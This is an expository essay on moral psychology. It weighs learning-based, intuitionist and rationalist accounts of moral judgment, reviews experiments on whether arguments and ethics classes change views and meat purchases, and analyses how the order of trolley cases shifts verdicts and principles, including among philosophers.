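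Neither point is decisive. In the 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues, about half of the answers accepted the sacrifice in Footbridge, so agreement is well below 90%. Under the learning rule, a stored value settles near the average result of an action, however often a person performs it. A boy who pushes people more often than his sister does will end up more averse to pushing only if his pushes turn out worse than hers. If pushing usually gets him what he wants, he should end up less averse.

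A more awkward finding for Cushman is that people object just as much when the bystander pushes the man with a long pole. That is an unusual way to hurt somebody, and Cushman had predicted that people would judge unusual methods less harshly.

As Ayars said, in 2016 there was little direct evidence that changing people's histories changes their moral views. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports experiments that varied whether following a moral rule or weighing costs and benefits led to good results. Over repeated trials, participants' choices shifted toward whichever approach had worked. Their judgments shifted less, and in the second experiment the effect on judgments was not statistically significant. Participants' ratings also suggested model-based learning, which is not the kind Cushman uses to explain deontological verdicts.

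Ayars's last objection is to Cushman's account of harm as a means. Diverting the trolley also harms a person, and everyone who reads the case knows it will. If harming people has led to bad outcomes in the past, the stored value should count against Switch as well, unless people learn values only for what they intend and not for what they merely foresee. Ayars finds little evidence for this restriction and notes that Miller and colleagues themselves allow stored values to depend on foreseen consequences. Crockett's explanation avoids this problem because it does not require harm as a means and harm as a side effect to have different histories.

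### When an aversion deserves trust

The philosopher Peter Railton rates intuition more highly than the contrast so far suggests. He argues that experience can teach people detailed models of their social world, which can shape their feelings without conscious reasoning. A teacher might sense that a joke will humiliate a pupil before she can say why. On Railton's view, her unease would be a quick estimate of the joke's consequences. If he is right, an intuition that persists despite an argument against it may reflect information that the argument leaves out.

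An outdated aversion and a well-informed one may feel the same. The learning rule suggests checking whether the past results reflected anything that matters and whether the action still has the same results. The first check is needed because r in the formula could stand for a victim's distress or for a parent's slap, and a value learned from slaps mainly reflects what the parent disliked.

Ruth's aversion fails on both counts. She learned it from punishment, but nobody on the ward punishes her for speaking up, and her silence could now let a patient receive the wrong dose. She has good reason to override the feeling and to expect it to fade slowly as she keeps speaking up.

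In another case, Tom is wondering whether to hide their mother's bad test results from his brother until the brother returns from a holiday. He concludes that the lie would do no harm, since his brother couldn't help anyway and would have a peaceful week. It still feels wrong. Suppose Tom's earlier lies of this kind usually came out, and the people he had tried to protect were hurt and trusted him less. People resent being deceived as much as ever, so that experience is still relevant. The lie looked harmless because he ignored the chance of being found out. His feeling gives him a reason to look for what he left out, though it doesn't prove that lying would be wrong. Crockett makes a similar point in favor of deontological rules, which can keep people out of trouble when they can't predict the outcome.

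The aversion to pushing someone off a footbridge is reliable in ordinary life, where a push would almost certainly kill the person and save nobody. In the footbridge puzzle, the push would save five people, and hardly anyone has experience of a push like that. People's aversion is therefore weak evidence about whether that push would be wrong.

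## Rationalist accounts: do arguments change judgments and conduct?

Someone can conclude that her aversion to pushing the man is poor evidence that it would be wrong, and still judge that pushing him is wrong. Rationalists think reasoning can change that judgment too. Some defend this view by arguing that intuition involves reasoning, and others point to arguments that have changed people's minds.

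### Inference without awareness

The philosopher Joshua May takes the first approach in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). For May, people reason whenever they form one belief on the basis of others, even if it takes an instant and they could not report the steps. Much of what Haidt calls intuition would then count as reasoning. In experiments by Liane Young and colleagues, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee. People judge her more harshly when she believes the powder is poison but it is harmless sugar than when she believes it is sugar but it is poison and the friend dies. To judge her this way, they have to infer what she thought she was doing. Moral judgments also depend on whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and on whether someone caused it or only allowed it. May thinks unconscious inference explains this pattern better than an immediate emotional reaction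 does.

May also argues that emotions have little effect on moral judgment except through reasoning. Part of the evidence is that disgust unrelated to the act being judged barely changes people's verdicts. Emotions can still guide inference. For example, compassion might make someone notice that a joke has hurt a bystander, and the hurt then counts as a reason against the joke. May doubts that psychopaths show what happens when emotion alone is missing, because they also have trouble with attention and with learning from punishment. May holds that believing an act is right can move people to do it, even if it satisfies no desire they already had.

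Haidt could accept most of this and still doubt that conscious reasoning often changes a moral judgment. May can answer that an inference changes when its premises do. Someone who learns that the powder was the friend's own medicine will stop blaming the woman at once. But this person has changed a factual belief and kept the same values, so the example does not show that reasoning can revise values.

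The argument about emotion is also incomplete. Sentimentalists think moral judgments come from the emotions that the act itself provokes, but the disgust experiments tested emotions with some other source. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that when two moral rules conflict, the one backed by the stronger emotion wins. This is hard to test by removing the emotion, because it comes with the thought of the act. Cushman's theory offers another alternative, in which people could have learned a separate aversion to intended harm and would not need to infer its wrongness each time. May shows how much can go into an intuition, but leaves open how often an argument can change one.

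### Comparing two cases

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how conscious reasoning could revise a moral verdict through what they call moral consistency reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an optimistic answer to the worry that fast and slow processes give conflicting results.

Phelps-Roper's change of mind about the picket sign fits their description well. She began with opposite verdicts on two cases, believing that gay people deserved execution and that her mother did not. She then needed a difference between the cases that could justify this. The church's answer was that her mother had repented, but Abitbol's objection had ruled that out, and Phelps-Roper found no other adequate answer. She had to abandon one of the verdicts, and she gave up the sign.

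Consistency reasoning can compare two cases directly, without the general principle that reflective equilibrium usually involves. This is probably closer to how people argue. Phelps-Roper, for example, did not need a theory of punishment to see the inconsistency.

The difficult step is deciding that no relevant difference exists, because any two cases differ in some way. She could have said that her mother was a different person. But people could give that answer in every comparison, and if they accepted it, they could never use consistency to settle a disagreement. Subtler differences are harder to dismiss. The philosopher Frances Kamm advises people to trust their judgments about cases and keep looking for a principle, even a surprising one, that accounts for all of them. Someone who follows this advice may take a very long time to change her mind.

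Consistency also does not determine which verdict should be revised. Phelps-Roper could have concluded that her mother deserved to die. She presumably never considered this, because she loved her mother. The argument forced her to change one of her verdicts, but feeling may have determined which one. A social intuitionist would say that feeling was the important cause. Still, she had held both verdicts for years, and without the argument she would have had no reason to choose between them.

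### A single counterexample

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested a related conflict, between a judgment about a particular case and a general principle. In their Transplant case, the only way to save five dying patients is to take another person's organs, which will kill that person. Almost everyone rejects this, but most people also agree that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

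In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. One group's last story was Transplant, and the other group never saw it. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider without numbers, which made the rating hard to remember. People who had judged Transplant agreed with the principle 0.79 standard deviations less than those who hadn't. About six hours later, 67 returned and rated it again, and the difference was still 0.59.

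The second experiment, which 117 people completed, included participants who rated the principle only at the later session. The researchers randomly paired ratings from people who had seen Transplant with ratings from people who had not. If there were no difference between the groups, the person who had not seen Transplant would agree more in 50% of pairs. That person agreed more in about 80% of pairs among people who had also rated the principle earlier, and in 67% among those rating it for the first time. People seem to have noticed the conflict and lowered their opinion of the principle before anyone asked about it.

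This is good evidence that one example can change what people say about a principle. But six hours is a short time for judging whether their values changed. The example may also have clarified the principle without changing anybody's values, if people had not realized that "whatever means necessary" includes killing an innocent person. Horne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think most people would have had killing in mind. Haidt could also point out that people kept their intuition about Transplant and revised their view of the principle.

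### Reading reasons for the other side

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, found that reading reasons had consistently small effects on people's choices in moral dilemmas. Participants chose between two options, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their choice more often than those who read only supporting ones, but whatever participants read, they were more likely to keep their choice than to change it. Their first choice predicted their final choice far better than the reasons they read.

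Participants also rated the reasons for their own side more favorably, which Stanley and colleagues attribute partly to bias. Bias may play a part, but people who chose an option because its reasons seemed better would give the same ratings. To separate the two explanations, researchers could assign people a side at random and see whether they come to prefer its reasons. It is also hard to change people's minds about a dilemma with two options, because most people can think of the main reasons for both before they choose. Even so, the small effects are evidence against any rationalist account on which people readily correct their verdicts when they read a good reason.

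People also change their answers when nobody has given them an argument. In a Duke University thesis, Rehren (2020) studied how stable moral judgments are over time, using sacrificial dilemmas and two questionnaires about moral values. Answers to the dilemmas and the questionnaires were similarly stable. When judgments did change, people changing their minds in response to reasons could not easily explain the shift. So without a comparison group, a changed answer is weak evidence that an argument has persuaded someone.

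### Arguing alone and arguing together

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people reason badly on their own and much better in discussion. In their view, people looking for reasons favor their own side and settle for weak arguments. People assess others' reasons more critically, and can recognize a strong argument even if they dislike its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber apply this view to morality in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*.

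They think Haidt is largely right about solitary reasoning. In the 1970s, Melvin Snyder and colleagues asked students to evaluate an old comedy and let them choose between two screens. A person sat in front of each screen, and one wore heavy metal leg braces. When the screens showed different films, students tended to choose whichever film let them avoid the person with braces. When both screens showed the same film, students were much less likely to avoid that person. The first result looks like rationalization, and the second suggests that people need an excuse for avoiding someone and may behave better when they cannot find one.

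A clever person can usually find a justification for their conduct. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal and owned nearly two hundred slaves. He defended his opposition to immediate emancipation by arguing that black people felt grief only briefly, and that they needed less sleep but were also inclined to sleep whenever they were idle. Benjamin Franklin freed his slaves in his lifetime, and George Washington provided for the freeing of his in his will. Mercier and Sperber suggest that Jefferson's intelligence helped him avoid doing the same.

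Their evidence that discussion improves moral judgment starts with a study of children. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told nine-year-olds about John, who opens a door and breaks six cups he could not have known were behind it, and David, who breaks one cup while trying to get sweets when his mother is out. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. The researchers then had pairs of children who disagreed discuss who was naughtier. These pairs were five times more likely to settle on David than on John. If the children had simply given in to the majority view, more pairs should have chosen John. But the children who initially chose David may have been more mature and confident, and their partners may have deferred to that confidence.

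Adults can learn from each other even where they have strong reasons for distrust. In 1998, a bomb planted by a splinter group of the Irish Republican Army killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland. Researchers later brought Catholics and Protestants from the area together to discuss education policy, including religiously mixed schools. The participants learned a good deal about the policy and changed their minds on several points. They also found each other more trustworthy and open to reason than they had expected. Since they learned about the policy, they may have revised their beliefs about what would work more than they revised their values.

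Mercier and Sperber's largest example is the British campaign against the slave trade. Abolitionists addressed a consistency argument to the whole country, pointing out that Britain prided itself on liberty and Christianity while trading in human beings. The argument alone was not enough, partly because the slavers claimed that Africans were better off as slaves and that abolition would ruin British towns. So Thomas Clarkson spent years collecting evidence about the trade, and William Wilberforce used the slavers' own sources against them in Parliament. For example, a well-known defender of slavery had written that slaves who worked least had the most children, and Wilberforce replied that, if so, milder treatment would make the trade unnecessary. Three-quarters of the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, and both houses voted to end the trade in 1807.

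The abolitionist campaign shows that argument can be part of a major moral change, but not how much of the change argument caused. Mercier and Sperber mention the influence of the economy and international politics. Abolitionists also published poems and the autobiographies of former slaves, which may have influenced readers' sympathies in the way Haidt's model describes.

Mercier and Sperber's theory also has to explain why people so rarely yield to a good argument in the laboratory. They say that a person may have a sound intuition she cannot put into words, or may trust experts who she thinks could answer the argument. This could account for the dumbfounding interviews, but it fits the results of Stanley and colleagues less well, because their participants were assessing reasons that other people had supplied. Perhaps a list of reasons persuades people less than a conversation does because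 nobody replies to their objections.

### A semester of moral philosophy

A university course gives people time to raise objections. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) surveyed 137 students at the start and end of an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 students who were not taking it. The students gave their views on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia, immigration restrictions and eating meat, on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated how much each view came from intuition or emotion, and how much from deliberation.

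Over the semester, the philosophy students' views changed by 0.26 points more than the other students' views, regardless of direction. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides on an issue. Their views on eating meat and on buying luxuries instead of giving to charity changed most, while their views on abortion hardly changed. The instructor kept his own opinions private. On the two subjects where views changed most, students agreed with each other less at the end than at the start, so they were probably not just copying their classmates.

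The philosophy students reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition by the end. Only the decline in intuition predicted a change of view, while more deliberation went with more confidence. Oktar and colleagues conclude that arguments change minds mainly by making people doubt their intuitions. They point out that the students who changed most had relied heavily on intuition and then largely stopped, whereas Haidt's model would predict the most change where intuition was weak to begin with.

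The evidence for this idea is thin. A student's view moved only about 0.04 points more for each point by which her reliance on intuition fell. Nisbett and Schachter's experiment with electric shocks also suggests that people are poor judges of what causes their opinions. A student who has just changed her mind may call her old view intuitive because she no longer believes it. Half of the philosophy students also spent part of their weekly discussions on how intuition can bias judgment, and this made little detectable difference.

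### What students bought for lunch

Students could report new views in a questionnaire without changing how they live, so *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) examined what students bought to eat. The study began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and others covered charity. Students enrolled without knowing which topic they would get, but the researchers could not fully randomize the groups.

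Students in the meat groups read an article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. About a week later, 43% of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the students who had discussed charity.

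The team also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among the researchers, Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat after the lesson, but Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change.

In their later study of 730 students, everyone read and discussed the Rachels article, but only half of the groups watched the video in class. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who were not taking the courses. The table shows the percentage of purchases that contained meat before and after the lesson in both studies. Purchases of $4.99 or more are the better guide to meals, because many smaller ones are snacks and drinks.

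| Group | All purchases, before and after | $4.99 or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First study, charity lesson | 27.9%, 28.7% | 51.6%, 51.9% |
| First study, meat lesson with optional video | 28.1%, 24.8% | 51.6%, 45.3% |
| Second study, no lesson | 30.7%, 30.4% | 52.0%, 53.0% |
| Second study, meat lesson without video | 29.8%, 25.1% | 50.0%, 46.8% |
| Second study, meat lesson with video | 29.6%, 20.9% | 51.4%, 36.7% |

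Schwitzgebel was wrong, at least about this topic. But very few students seem to have become vegetarians. In the first study, the team examined the receipts of the students who bought the least meat and found only one who seemed to have stopped eating it. Most of the decline came from many students eating somewhat less meat.

The video made no detectable difference to what students said. After the lesson in the second study, 51% of those who had seen it agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 56% of those who had not. At the end of class, 36% of those who had seen it pledged to avoid such meat for a day, compared with 41% of those who had not. But purchases fell further among students who had seen the video. Among the others, the decline was only just statistically significant for all purchases and not significant for the larger ones. Footage may affect habits more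 than opinions, but receipts from 113 students are too few to establish this. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think the evidence favors reading and discussion having some effect without the video.

Students might also have been imitating their teaching assistants, since all the assistants who led meat groups in the first study were vegetarians. In the second study most of them were not, and meat purchases fell by about the same amount whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian. The influence of classmates is harder to rule out. Almost nobody took the pledge in some groups, while 11 of 14 students did in another. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would take the pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

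Other results from the first study make the effect look less secure. The researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of those who used it bought a vegetarian or vegan item, whether they had discussed meat or charity. Only about a third of the students used the voucher, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Both lessons used a well-known philosophical argument, but the charity lesson did not move students toward its conclusion and may even have backfired. Students in that group read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life, yet afterward they were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries.

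It is also unclear whether students ate less meat because they had changed their moral views. In the first study, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was only −0.13. In the second, 20% of purchases by students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical included meat, compared with 26% of purchases by students who did not. Some students may have already disapproved of factory farming and then started to act on that view. Others may have found meat less appetizing.

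The effect in the first study lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following their second group for longer. They describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health and tracked their purchases for a full academic year. The share of purchases containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level. The lesson was different, so students who had heard a moral argument might not have returned to their old habits in the same way.

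These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that philosophy may change people mostly when they first encounter it, so professors have already changed as much as they were going to. Another possibility is that people's conduct depends heavily on what they think their peers do. A class discussion can change a student's idea of how many others are thinking of giving up meat, while an ethicist who writes another article on the subject still has the same peers.

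## Order effects: how the sequence of cases shapes principles

The order in which people consider moral cases can change their verdicts, even though order is not a reason to change them. People who judge Footbridge before Switch are harder on the bystander who diverts the trolley than people who judge Switch first. Such order effects matter to anyone who hopes to revise values by reflection, because people have to think about cases one at a time, in some order.

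To measure the effect, experimenters divide people at random into two groups. Both groups read the same cases in opposite orders, rating each case before seeing the next. The experimenters then compare the groups' ratings of the same case, or count how many people in each group rated two cases equally bad.

Order effects have held up better than the effects of disgust. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) separates priming effects from framing effects, which psychologists used to group together as evidence that judgment is unstable. Order effects belong with framing effects, in which how a problem is presented changes the answer.

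### Philosophers' verdicts and principles

Many philosophers have known the trolley cases for years, which might help them resist order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of cases to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The table shows how many people gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating on a seven-point scale.

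| Group | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| The 91 philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who began with Footbridge tended to condemn the push and then rate diverting the trolley as similarly bad. Those who began with Switch often approved of diverting the trolley but did not then approve of the push. Order had similar effects on two other pairs of cases: a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl, and snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer one.

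After judging the cases, participants had to say whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than, or the same as saving several with one death as a side effect. Those who answer "worse" accept the doctrine of double effect, the orthodox philosophical explanation of why diverting the trolley may be permissible but pushing the man is not. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Footbridge first. The order of the drunk-driver cases mattered too. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to distinguish the cases, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among the ethicists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

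Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophical skill in such cases largely means finding principles to rationalize verdicts that have other causes. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not follow their verdicts in this way, perhaps because they did not connect an abstract question with stories they had read much earlier. If so, training had made the philosophers better at matching their principles to their verdicts, which also made their principles more susceptible to whatever had influenced the verdicts.

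Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, objected that finding a principle to fit one's judgments about cases is a respectable way to do ethics. He is right, and reflective equilibrium depends on this method. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may even be correct. But he objects that these philosophers would have found a different principle if they had read the same stories in another order, and they would not accept the order as a reason for holding either principle.

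### More time and more expertise

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Footbridge or Trapdoor, in which a lever drops the man onto the track.

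The instructions asked half of the participants to reflect on each case by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of it. These participants saw the question only after a 15-second delay. They spent about twice as long on each case as the others did, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49. A philosopher who followed the instructions while reading Switch had a good chance of thinking of Footbridge before seeing it.

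None of this made a detectable difference to the order effect. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Footbridge changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of people who rated Switch and Footbridge equally was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Switch and Trapdoor, the figures were 46% and 70%. People who had to reflect were less likely overall to rate their two cases equally (39%, compared with 54% of the others), but order affected both groups about as much.

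Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about these beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise on them. Order affected each of these groups at least as much as it affected the other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance. The subgroups were too small to rule out a modest benefit of expertise, but the comparison of all philosophers with everyone else was large enough to detect even a small benefit.

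This result is strange because experts should be able to remember what they think. The philosopher Regina Rini gives the example of Peter Singer, who has written for decades about whether we must help distant strangers if we must save a drowning child. If someone asked him about it at a conference, he would not need to work out his answer again. Apparently many philosophers who say they have a settled view of the trolley problem do work out their answer again, or they misjudge how settled their view is. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the order of cases would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the problem, but they have found no level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

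The most striking result of 2012 did not reappear, however. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. But only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a fair comparison. The choice of cases did affect another principle. When asked about harming one person to help several, 32% of philosophers who had seen Trapdoor said it was better to do the harm in a personal, face-to-face way, compared with 22% of those who had seen Footbridge, which involves a push. There is therefore good evidence that order changes verdicts, but weaker evidence that the change carries over to principles.

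### Why Switch moves and Footbridge stays put

*Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) describes a pattern in earlier experiments. People tend to judge a widely accepted act more harshly after judging a widely condemned one, but judging the accepted act first does little to soften their view of the condemned one. In a study by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, for example, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley if they judged Switch first, and 78% if they judged Footbridge first. Acceptance of pushing the man off the footbridge was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

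Wiegmann and colleagues had 50 people judge five cases in which one death would save three workers. Half began with Switch and moved through three intermediate cases to Footbridge, and the other half saw the cases in reverse order. Everyone rated whether the agent should act on a scale from 1 to 6. Footbridge averaged 2.16 in both orders. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first but 2.68 when it came last, so the average verdict changed from favorable to unfavorable.

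Of the 20 people who began with Footbridge and rejected the push, 17 still rejected the sacrifice when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began with Switch and accepted the sacrifice, 11 rejected it when they reached Footbridge. People in a separate sample, who each judged only one case, gave ratings close to those of the people who began with Switch. Starting with Footbridge therefore had a large effect on later verdicts, while starting with Switch had little.

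The effect may have been so strong because each case differed only slightly from the one before. Someone who condemns the push and then goes straight to Switch can easily treat it as a different kind of case. When the details change a few at a time, there is no obvious point at which to change the verdict. The team did not vary how much the cases differed, so this explanation rests on a comparison with other experiments.

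They suggest two causes for the asymmetry. One is that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. A parent thinks of a reason for forbidding a child to play with knives, but not for letting the child breathe. Someone who condemns the push may therefore come up with a rule, such as "You must not kill an innocent person", and apply it to every later case, while someone who starts by accepting the sacrifice in Switch may form no rule to apply. The other possible cause is emotion. The push may provoke a feeling strong enough to influence the next verdict and to keep the verdict on Footbridge stable, while Switch provokes too little feeling to do either. The first explanation treats order effects as reasoning from a principle, while the second is closer to Haidt's picture. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, and both could be true.

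Order may also affect some judgments more than others because people are less sure about some questions. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) asked people how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserved. The order of the two questions affected ratings of punishment but not of wrongness, and the team thinks this is because the punishment question was more ambiguous.

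In legal cases, the second verdict does not always move toward the first. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 people. In one, participants imagined they were judges deciding whether a patient could lawfully end his life in a hospital so that his organs could save two people. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% granted the application if they saw this case first, but only 39% did after judging an otherwise identical patient with depression. This resembles the trolley results.

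Another study used two stories about starving sailors in a lifeboat who killed and ate one of the crew. In one, the captain and the mate secretly chose the apprentice and killed him while he slept. In the other, all three drew lots, and the captain lost and let the others kill him. People rated how reasonable it was for the apprentice's killers to plead that circumstances had forced them. The average rating was 51.5 out of 100 among people who saw this case first, but 36.2 among those who had already judged the fairer killing of the captain, because the contrast made the killing of the apprentice look worse.

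A wish to be consistent would not produce this result. When Troop and Lagnado used other ways to tell people about a fairer method of choosing the victim, the verdicts did not change as they had after the captain's case. This counts against the natural explanation that the lottery reminded people that the sailors could have chosen fairly. Most participants (61%) thought the earlier case had not influenced them.

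### A toy example: two people and four cases

Suppose Nadia and Owen have exactly the same moral intuitions about the four trolley cases. Each intuition has a score from −10 (clearly wrong) to +10 (clearly fine), which is the verdict they would give if they saw that case alone. After the first case, they both adjust each new verdict halfway toward the one they have just given:

new verdict = ½ × intuition + ½ × previous verdict

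Nadia works down the table from Switch, and Owen works up it from Footbridge. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Shared intuition | Nadia's verdict | Owen's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | +7 | +7 | +2.75 |
| Loop | +1 | +4 | −1.5 |
| Trapdoor | −1 | +1.5 | −4 |
| Footbridge | −7 | −2.75 | −7 |

In Loop, where the side track leads back to the five people, Nadia averages her intuition of +1 with her previous verdict of +7 and gets +4. Owen has the same intuition, but he averages it with his verdict of −4 on Trapdoor and gets −1.5.

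They then look for a principle. Nadia has accepted every sacrifice except the push, so she concludes that one may sacrifice a person to save more people as long as one does not use physical force on him. Owen has rejected every case except Switch. In the three he rejected, the man's death is the means of saving the five, so he concludes that one must never use a person's death as a means. Each principle fits all four of its owner's verdicts but not the intuitions they began with, since Nadia's permits Trapdoor and Owen's forbids Loop.

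In real experiments, earlier verdicts mostly make later ones less favorable. If Nadia and Owen adjusted a verdict only when the previous one was less favorable, Owen's verdicts would stay the same and Nadia would report her intuitions unchanged. They would still disagree about Loop. Nadia would need a principle that allows Loop and forbids Trapdoor, perhaps that one may turn a threat toward somebody but may not drop somebody into its path.

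Suppose they both go back through the cases in reverse, using the original rule and ignoring their new principles. Nadia's verdicts become −1.9 for Trapdoor, −0.4 for Loop and +3.3 for Switch, so she accepts only Switch, as Owen did the first time. Owen ends up accepting everything but the push, as Nadia did the first time. The order of the cases therefore has a lasting effect only if they start using their principles to decide cases, because Nadia will then approve of Trapdoor whatever she judged before it.

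### Learning from the first case

Revising a verdict after seeing another case can be reasonable. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) distinguish two effects that experimenters had conflated. In an updating effect, people judge the second case differently because they have already seen the first, and they may have learned something from it. In an ordering effect, people who have seen the same material make different judgments because they saw it in a different order. Most of the evidence about philosophical thought experiments concerns updating effects, which give no reason on their own to call a judgment unreliable.

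Even genuine ordering effects can be reasonable. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl has different evidence from a child who sees the scowl first. Horne and Livengood add that perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning are all affected by order, so anyone who distrusted every judgment that is sensitive to order would have few left to trust.

The usual design makes it hard to test whether order effects reflect learning, because participants cannot revise their earlier answers. Someone who sees Footbridge after Switch may realize that she was too quick to approve of diverting the trolley, but she cannot change her rating of Switch. Her recorded ratings will differ even though she would now rate both cases the same. A better experiment would ask for both verdicts again at the end. If people were learning, the groups that saw the cases in different orders should then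 agree. The 2012 result was important because the question about double effect came after participants had seen all the cases, but unfortunately the result did not reappear. Still, learning is a poor explanation of the shift among philosophers who have known the cases for years.

Campbell and Kumar read the same experiments more hopefully, as evidence of consistency reasoning. They think people who condemn the push see no relevant difference between the cases, and so condemn diverting the trolley too. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that the results have several competing explanations and that none of the experiments tested this one. They also point out that seeing Footbridge first moved ratings of Switch by only about half a point on a seven-point scale in the 2012 study, a small change compared with coming to believe that slavery is unjust. The shift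 in the 2015 study was about twice as large, but still much smaller than that kind of change in moral belief.

They also warn against generalizing from trolley cases to the rest of morality. Verdicts on these cases may well be unusually unstable, because many people feel torn about them and have never had to act on their answers. The order effect may also be fragile. An experiment in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* put an unrelated, nonmoral item between Footbridge and Switch and found no order effect. We should expect firmly held verdicts to shift much less, as Footbridge itself suggests.

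Expertise may also help with some distortions but not others. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one story, a man can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should make the noise when the question mentioned the five he would save than when it mentioned the fisherman he would kill. The wording had no significant effect on moral philosophers.

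The philosophers in Horvath and Wiegmann's study did no better than laypeople on a puzzle about a disaster, in which people choose between saving some of the victims for certain and gambling on saving all or none. The philosophers in the 2015 study had also done badly on it. 79% of them chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% did when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved. Across all five kinds of framing, Horvath and Wiegmann found a somewhat smaller effect among philosophers than among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wiegmann has also said that the effect among laypeople is probably real, but that the philosophers' advantage on the shark story might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

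A survey may be a poor test of philosophers' expertise. In their work, philosophers seldom judge a series of cases without a theoretical question in mind, and they can return to a case for years. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the use of thought experiments in ethics against these studies. But most readers of a philosophical article are not specialists in its topic, and their reactions help determine which arguments gain acceptance.

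### More than one equilibrium

In the toy example, Nadia's principles fit her verdicts and Owen's fit his, as narrow reflective equilibrium requires. They started from the same intuitions and made no logical errors. If real people adjust their verdicts even roughly this way, what someone would value on reflection may depend on which cases she considers first.

The order in which philosophers first met these cases may also have shaped the views of the field as a whole. Michael Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, pointed out that philosophers first met Loop in an article by Thomson that presented it alongside the ordinary Switch case. He wondered whether they would have found diverting the trolley in Loop permissible if they had first met a looping case alongside Footbridge. In a lecture, he once showed undergraduates a case like Footbridge and then a looping case of his own, before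 they had seen Switch. By a show of hands, most of those who offered an opinion said that killing the one person was wrong in both. This is weak evidence, and when Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at whether the order of cases in published papers predicted the papers' conclusions, they found no strong relationship.

In law, the order of cases could have more lasting consequences, because later courts follow earlier decisions even when they would have decided differently. If the patient with depression comes to court before the patient with multiple sclerosis, the first ruling may shape the law for both. Troop and Lagnado tested laypeople, and experienced judges may be less affected by order, but precedent would preserve any effect it had on them.

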